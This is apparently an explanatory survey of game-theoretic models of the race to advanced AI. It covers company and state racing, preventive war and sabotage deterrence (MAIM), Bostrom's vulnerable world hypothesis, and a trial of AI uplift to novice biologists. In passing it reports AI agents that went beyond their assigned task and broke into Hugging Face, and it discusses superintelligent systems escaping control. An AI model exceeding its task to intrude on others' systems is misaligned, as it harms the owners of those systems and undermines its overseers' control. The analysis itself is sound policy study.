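The full model in Roussel and colleagues includes a gap in capability between the states and uncertainty about who will win. These produce four situations, which they call worlds:

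| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause because racing isn't worth the risk |
| Trust | Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race |

Preemption is most likely when the states are nearly even. A state with a large lead may pause and still expect to win, and by staying ahead it also keeps a riskier rival from winning. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can make a moratorium easier, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps make a moratorium easier. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team that fears catastrophe much more than defeat has a low e.

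The 15% risk is a weak point because it is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement of what surveys of AI researchers imply. If racing carried a 5% risk, a joint pause would be stable in the simplified table only if C exceeded 9, rather than 2.3. States also act on what they believe about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that public and expert concern is growing, but opinion polls don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

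#### Changing what the players stand to gain

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make whoever deploys an AI system without a safety certificate forfeit a deposit. Only the player that deploys would lose the deposit, so it wouldn't cancel out when a player compares deploying with not deploying. To match society's total loss, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan accepts is impossible for global ruin. A smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployment. The other way is to share the gains. In the example with D at 400, the player that came second would need to receive about 47% of the system's value.

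Inspections help less in Tan's model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. While both players are far from finishing, inspections keep them from rushing, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has no reason to hurry. Near the end, inspections may show the trailing player that it is about to lose everything, and it may then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Sharing the gains would reduce this danger, since the loser would still receive something.

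In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the basic model both states choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes competition worse, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the prospect of future retaliation can hold firms back. One important difference is that their firms can only speed up or slow down, not sabotage each other. When Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, he finds that conditions for cooperation could appear. This puts him closer to Roussel and colleagues than to Tan on whether shared danger can restrain a race.

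### The number of companies and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh leave the choice between speed and safety out of their September model.

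They find that a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but firms race even then. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Tan reaches the same result with a different model, and neither model requires anyone to be irrational or to doubt the danger.

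Firms with more resources, such as computing power, always develop AGI faster. The extra resources also make AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. A plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain from AGI also has something to protect, and spends part of the extra resources on protecting it. If this is right, limiting the supply of AI chips could make a crowded race safer and a race between two or three firms more dangerous.

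Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Tan about what one company can do alone. In their model, if a firm credibly commits to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. In his model, each player's rival will deploy regardless, so one player's restraint doesn't affect what the other does.

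Companies may also have selfish reasons to want rules that apply to everyone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. A company's support doesn't show that a particular rule is good, since an established company could also support rules that keep new competitors out. Reducing the number of firms also concentrates power over a very important technology, a harm this model isn't designed to measure.

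### Evidence from AI companies

The models show how a race could weaken safety, but we can only learn whether it does from how real companies behave. One of the clearest cases is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to use as its AI models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version of the policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

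The new condition closely resembles the result for public information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. It also makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime, where it isn't worthwhile for a developer to slow down alone. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dropping such a pledge would remove a reason for rivals to slow down. That holds only if rivals believe the pledge, and a company can rewrite its own policy at any time.

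The case is good evidence that competition influenced a safety commitment at a company that presents itself as unusually careful, but weaker evidence that the change made a catastrophe more likely. The old pledge might have had little effect if less cautious companies had gone ahead during a pause. It can also be hard to tell whether a company is responding to commercial pressure or sincerely believes that pausing alone would be useless.

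Tan cites an earlier case, in which OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned. The team worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. Safety researchers who left AI companies that year complained that release dates were taking priority over safety. Their complaints fit the models well, but people who resign in protest are not representative of a company's staff, and a company can close one team and continue the work elsewhere.

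### Whether states are really racing

The case that states are racing is less clear, because the people making it often have an interest in the conclusion. A company that wants less regulation can say that any delay would help China, and a government agency can use the same argument to ask for more money. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment. One company's plans don't show that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first, or that it would refuse to pause if the United States did.

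The language of a race can also exaggerate what the loser would suffer. *Against racing to AGI*, which argues that racing is in nobody's interest, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Anyone who believes this has an e close to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model and will accept a lot of risk to win. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the argument that "they" will build superintelligence if "we" don't. It lets readers enter their own probability of doom, which is useful because the right choice depends heavily on such estimates.

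The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the competition is real. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by financial and physical constraints. The evidence for the race between companies doesn't depend on China's intentions, and companies in one country could push one another to cut back on safety even if the rivalry between states were entirely rhetorical.

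Rhetoric can also start a race, even in Roussel and colleagues' Trust world. If American officials say often enough that China will never slow down, and Chinese officials conclude that the Americans are racing, both countries may speed up. Each would then have evidence for its suspicions, although neither had wanted to race. This is a reason to take the objection seriously.

Some analysts question how states should respond even if there is a race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, recommend that the United States prepare to avoid strategic disaster however AGI develops, rather than aim to win or try to slow progress. Such preparation would be valuable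 in any of the models, though it does little about a system that its developers release before making it safe.

How close foreign rivals are matters most for governments deciding whether to regulate their own companies. If a foreign rival would overtake those companies within months, strict rules at home could give it the lead without making the world safer. If the foreign threat is mostly exaggerated, the same rules would have little downside and could end a race between companies that no company can end alone.

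## War and sabotage between states

A state that is losing a race to superintelligence can speed up, or it can attack the leader's project with malicious software, missiles or a full-scale war. War harms both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examines why rational states sometimes fight anyway, and his reasons apply closely to AI.

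### Why states fight when both would prefer a settlement

Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win a war against B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This range exists even when one side is much stronger. To explain a war, one has to show why the two sides couldn't reach a settlement in this range or keep to it.

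#### Private information

States know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to hide this information or bluff about it. If both players in the example were certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

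The same problem would arise with AI. A state whose AI system can shut down a rival's air defences can't prove it without revealing the flaws the system exploits, which the rival would then repair. A state that leads in AI and fears sabotage also has a reason to understate its progress, so its rival can't trust its reassuring reports.

#### Commitments that nobody can trust

States can also go to war when they agree completely about each other's strength. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power in this way, though Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war.

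A few invented numbers show how his model applies to a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the $100 is now an annual prize, and each state values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Receiving the prize every year forever is then worth 100/(1 − 0.9), or $1,000. A war costs each side $200, and the winner takes the prize every year. The odds are even today, so war is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 200, or $300, to each side. Splitting the prize equally forever is worth $500 to each, so both would prefer that to war.

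Next year, however, A will finish a superintelligence that makes it certain to win any war. From then on, A can take the whole $100 every year. The most A can give B before then is this year's $100. A can promise B $50 a year forever, and would gain if B believed it, but nothing would make A keep the promise. B expects $300 from attacking now, so it attacks.

This result depends on the size of the shift in power and the cost of war. If A's chance of winning rose only to 55%, B could still hold out for a deal worth $250 next year, because fighting would then be worth that much to it. Peace could give B up to 100 + 0.9 × 250, or $325, which is better than war. Even with the larger shift, B would accept domination if a war cost it more than $400, as a nuclear war might.

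B may also doubt that A's project will succeed. Suppose that if it fails, the odds stay even and B can still hold out for $300. B then attacks only if it puts the project's chance of success above about 26%. Many governments may put it well below that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which reduces the risk of preventive war. But the paper adds that states might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, especially if a rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

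The leader could also try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. This looks hard if the adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain the advantage and abuse it. The paper considers it more realistic that they are unsure, in which case partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from attacking.

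The rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader could likewise share its models or chips. But if a concession is itself a source of power, the state that receives it could use that power to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them this way, and the two countries went to war. An AI leader might refuse to share its chips for the same reason.

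#### Stakes that cannot be divided

A decisive strategic advantage seems indivisible, because two states can't both dominate the world. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations for why rational states go to war, because states can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war.

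Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Suppose the United States and China agreed to toss a coin for the right to build superintelligence. Both might prefer this to a nuclear war, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement rather than let the winner become all-powerful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's analysis to AI, also treats commitment problems as more important than private information.

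### Katzke and Futerman's case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should conclude that the race is self-defeating. Their argument has six steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, its capabilities must grow too fast for others to keep up, and it must be able to neutralise their nuclear deterrents.
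2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first. Otherwise they would have no reason to race.
3. A rival that sees the leader about to gain such an advantage therefore has a reason to attack first.
4. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own country if it escaped control. The very rapid progress assumed in the first step also makes losing control more likely.
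5. If the system stays under control, the few people who command it gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.
6. States would therefore rather hold back together than race, and should race only if they expect others to.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the war in the third step might not happen. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the second step. The leader might keep its project secret, but the project is probably too large to hide. Or the rival might think it can still win, but then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety. Good security would stop the rival from keeping up by stealing research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

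The last step describes an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma. In the illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11%, so inspections could be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% sure. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on giving a low value to winning the race alone, which a government that trusts its engineers and its own constitution may reject.

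Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might race while fearing for its survival. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the second outcome just as bad as the first, whether or not China keeps control, so it builds. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

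This is an internal critique, so it has little force against people who reject the premises. If superintelligence gave its first developer only a modest and temporary lead, states would have less reason to race or to attack. The argument is more convincing against anyone who predicts that the winner will dominate the world and expects the losers to do nothing.

Their optimism about verification is harder to accept. They expect superintelligence projects to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because such projects would need the very largest data centres. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that AI capabilities advance broadly. A model built to be the best commercial programmer would probably also be better at AI research, so inspectors might find the same data centre and the same model whether the project was civilian or aimed at superintelligence.

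### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each major power threatens to sabotage any project that might soon give a rival sole control of superintelligence. The threat is meant to create stability, because states have little reason to start a project they expect to fail.

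*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that it relies on prevention, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. They think prevention is feasible because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also have weak security, and their chips come from fragile supply chains.

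The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes. For this arrangement to be stable, states must be able to observe one another's projects and share an understanding of which ones are unacceptable. They must also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. The proposal recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and agreeing on inspections, so that states need not rely on espionage alone.

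#### Detection

A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence. Analysts who count chips can also miss progress that comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

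Even good intelligence work would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large data centres serve such a project, and analysts flag 90% of those 20 and 5% of the others. They would flag 18 dangerous and 49 harmless data centres, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal would at least give states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to admit inspectors, but a state can't convincingly threaten to sabotage activity it can't yet see.

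#### Red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the red line of fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI objects that progress towards this point is gradual, so a state can approach it in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Later events support this objection. The share of Anthropic's research that AI systems did largely on their own rose sharply during 2026, but no single month stands out as the one when an attack would have been justified.

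Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by taking down the American power grid. They also expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But unlike a blackout, the share of a company's research done by its AI systems may be known only to insiders. MIRI recommends much earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. These would be easier to monitor but would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

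#### Effectiveness and escalation

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restart training from a saved version of the model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If each successful attack sets a project back three months, the attacker has to succeed four times a year to stop it from advancing. A government that hopes to dominate the world might accept such delays, and its rival would then have to threaten something worse.

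Security that protects a company's AI models from theft could also make a missile strike more likely, because it would make milder forms of sabotage less effective. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would carry out threats to sabotage each other's AI projects. They note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect this, the threat of sabotage gives them no reason to stop their project.

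Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if states are rational and don't cooperate, escalation is unavoidable with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM helps by making escalation gradual, because early, limited attacks show a rival that it has crossed a line, and that it can push a rival that doesn't give up towards less dangerous methods. They are right that states would be tempted to attack even without their proposal, but announcing a policy of sabotage doesn't necessarily reduce the danger, since it also makes such attacks more acceptable and calls for states to leave valuable projects exposed.

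Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of keeping it vulnerable. Resilience gives an attacker less to gain from a limited strike. But it doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a rival that fears domination by a well-protected project may see a larger war as its only option.

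### Accidental war

States could also end up in a war over AI because each fears a surprise attack. In the earlier example of a single $100 prize, war costs each side $20. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 75% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth 75 − 20, or $55, so each side needs at least $55 to accept peace, but there is only $100 to divide. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every settlement. More often, they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems, such as a misunderstanding, more likely to cause a war.

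AI might increase the advantage of striking first. Some analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* worry that it could locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that nuclear powers rely on to survive an attack, though others are less worried. If two states both feared this, each could attack because it expected the other to.

A misattributed attack could have the same effect. Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Suppose criminals use an AI system to disable part of China's power grid, a week after Washington threatened to sabotage a Chinese AI project. The code resembles American software, and the timing also suggests an American attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because developers will fear sabotage whoever carries it out. But the victim still has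 to decide whom to retaliate against, and a state with a policy of sabotage would be an obvious suspect.

An AI system could start a crisis without orders from anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had gone beyond their assigned task. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion by a leading American developer's systems, and American officials might have known nothing about it. The breach is good evidence that such an intrusion is possible, but not of how a government would respond.

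Simulations give some idea of how readily states might escalate, but their results are inconsistent. In a study cited by Hammond and colleagues, older language models ran simulated nations, and all of them escalated to some degree. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both down without stopping either. MIRI acknowledges that its sample is limited. Human players also know that nobody will die, which may make them more willing to escalate than real leaders.

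### From a damaged data centre to nuclear war

The possible outcomes cover most of the working scale. The placements below are rough judgements, since the damage depends heavily on the target:

| Event | Likely size | What could make it larger than intended |
|---|---|---|
| Covert interference with the training of a model | Small-scale, or too small to count | Nobody notices the damage, and the developer releases a faulty model |
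| Destruction of a large data centre by cyberattack or missile | Medium-scale, with billions of dollars of damage | Malicious software spreads to hospitals or power grids, or the building is near a city |
| War with conventional weapons between major powers | Medium-scale or global | One side fears for its nuclear weapons and uses them before it loses them |
| Nuclear attacks on several large cities | Global | Retaliation continues until most major cities are gone, and the survivors can't get food |

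A nuclear war that left survivors would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never rebuild.

If an attacker plans to destroy only one building, the victim doesn't know that the attack will stop there. This matters most if the building has several uses. If the same data centre trains new models and runs military systems, a strike against the training could look like the start of a larger war. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training and military systems apart, mainly so that inspectors don't learn military secrets, but this would also make it easier to recognise that a strike was limited.

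Measures that limit the damage from an attack can also make attacking more tempting. Katzke and Futerman note that a state may be more willing to strike if it can use conventional weapons or cyberattacks, because it expects a milder response. A remote data centre with few staff is a more tempting target for the same reason. Leaders are more likely to attack it if they believe they can do so without starting a war, and a single misjudgement could lead to a much larger conflict.

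## Destructive technology within reach of many actors

Only a few governments could start a war over superintelligence, and they can negotiate with one another. If a new technology let small groups kill millions of people, there could be thousands of potential attackers, some of whom would want nothing anyone could offer. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is partly about such technologies. He thinks general protection against them would require far more surveillance and much stronger global governance than exist today, and both could go badly wrong.

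### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

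Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, then couldn't have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. If the government had closed physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Eventually, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

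The hypothesis itself is more precise. It holds that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". (Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity.) The condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
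2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when they involve states' vital security interests.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

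### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization, and they require different kinds of coordination:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Why the damage happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear weapons | A few people with unusual motives can each cause mass destruction | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
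| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | Global governance that can bind those states |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Rules that all the important states adopt and enforce |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | People misjudge the danger | Better research, since coordinated people would also have gone ahead |

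Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a virus that killed billions after a single release, one success anywhere would cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

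In a Type 2b vulnerability, the damage comes from ordinary people acting on everyday motives. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some share of their annual income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that half would take it even to save less than 1%. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a saving of 2% to tempt them, this would help only where the saving was between 1% and 2%.

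Type 0 covers bad luck. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If they had made a similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the atmosphere had been flammable, everyone would have died.

But such an accident is Type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination. Suppose Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten years to rule it out. They might still have tested the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Bostrom would then count the accident as Type 2a, and he puts a race to superintelligence in the same category. A superintelligence with a flaw that nobody had reason to suspect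 would be closer to Type 0. AI could also create a Type 1 vulnerability by helping people make weapons, so no single remedy covers all the dangers of AI.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people can release a dangerous technology. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone else. If each member acts on their own judgement, the step is taken more often than it should be, because a single overoptimistic member can take it alone.

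Suppose ten laboratories have each developed an AI model that can design viruses, and publishing such a model would be a terrible mistake. Each laboratory has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. If all the laboratories instead relied on the same safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be only 5%.

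Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the laboratory that publishes is the one with the most favourable view of publication, which is a reason to suspect that its view is too favourable.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. If the ten laboratories agreed to publish only when at least six of them considered it safe, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall to about three in a million. Requiring all ten to agree would too often block beneficial publications. If each laboratory had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a beneficial publication dangerous, they would fail to publish it about 40% of the time.

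A laboratory that understands the curse can also allow for it without a formal agreement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that people are wrong to think the curse applies to every kind of agent. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each laboratory judges correctly 95% of the time. A laboratory that judges the model safe should be 95% confident of that if it knows nothing else. If it then learns that two others independently judged the model dangerous, its confidence should fall to 5%. This works only if laboratories know each other's conclusions, which competitors often keep secret.

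Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that even Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to applying it everywhere, since a lot of progress began with people who ignored prevailing opinion. But the objection is weaker where one mistake could kill millions. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the government. The writer, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Hobbyists still couldn't build hydrogen bombs, because the materials were so hard to get. People with instructions for making a deadly virus might not face the same obstacle.

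### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

AI could bring a Type 1 vulnerability closer by giving untrained people knowledge that only experts used to have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

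For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

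Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, again includes no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

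The trial is weak evidence about actual attacks, and it could overstate or understate the risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks as separate exercises, so even those who succeeded did not show they could carry out a whole project. But the models are now more than a year old, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Trained biologists might also benefit more than novices, because they can tell when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

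Even modest help from AI could matter if many people tried. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 groups attempt a biological attack over several decades, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, this would rise to about 24%. At 2.6 times, the top of the trial's interval, it would rise to about 41%. AI could also increase the number of attempts by making the first steps less daunting. The trial can't show whether it would, because the participants had all signed up to do the tasks.

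### Stabilisation and what it would involve

One of the four general ways Bostrom considers to protect a vulnerable world is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because civilization would stagnate permanently. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is more realistic, so that vaccines and disease monitoring, for example, arrive before the tools for making new viruses. This helps less if defence remains harder than attack even once both are fully developed.

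Another approach is to change people's motives, but this would do little against Type 1 vulnerabilities. Suppose 10,000 people would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, so assume the number is between 1 and 10,000, with each doubling equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation only if it took more than 5,000 of them. That range is one of about 13 doublings, so the risk would fall by about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% to 10%.

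That leaves preventive policing within states and stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if somebody seems to be preparing an attack. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

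Surveillance at home doesn't stop governments from attacking one another, so Type 2a vulnerabilities require global governance instead. Preventing an engineered pandemic might require both. If one country refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy, an attacker could work there and endanger everyone else.

For the transition to superintelligence, Bostrom and colleagues recommend such measures only if a catastrophic coordination failure would otherwise occur. The measures include intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology or knowledge, and a "singleton". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy. It could be a world government or one dominant state. This definition almost directly implies a danger of lock-in, because a singleton that can prevent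 any threat to its supremacy can also prevent a movement from replacing it with something better.

The condition is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Bostrom points out, a dangerous discovery could spread within days or even hours, while a surveillance system would take many years to build. The world would therefore have to build the system before it knew whether it needed one. Bostrom acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that could be used for totalitarian control even if nobody intends that.

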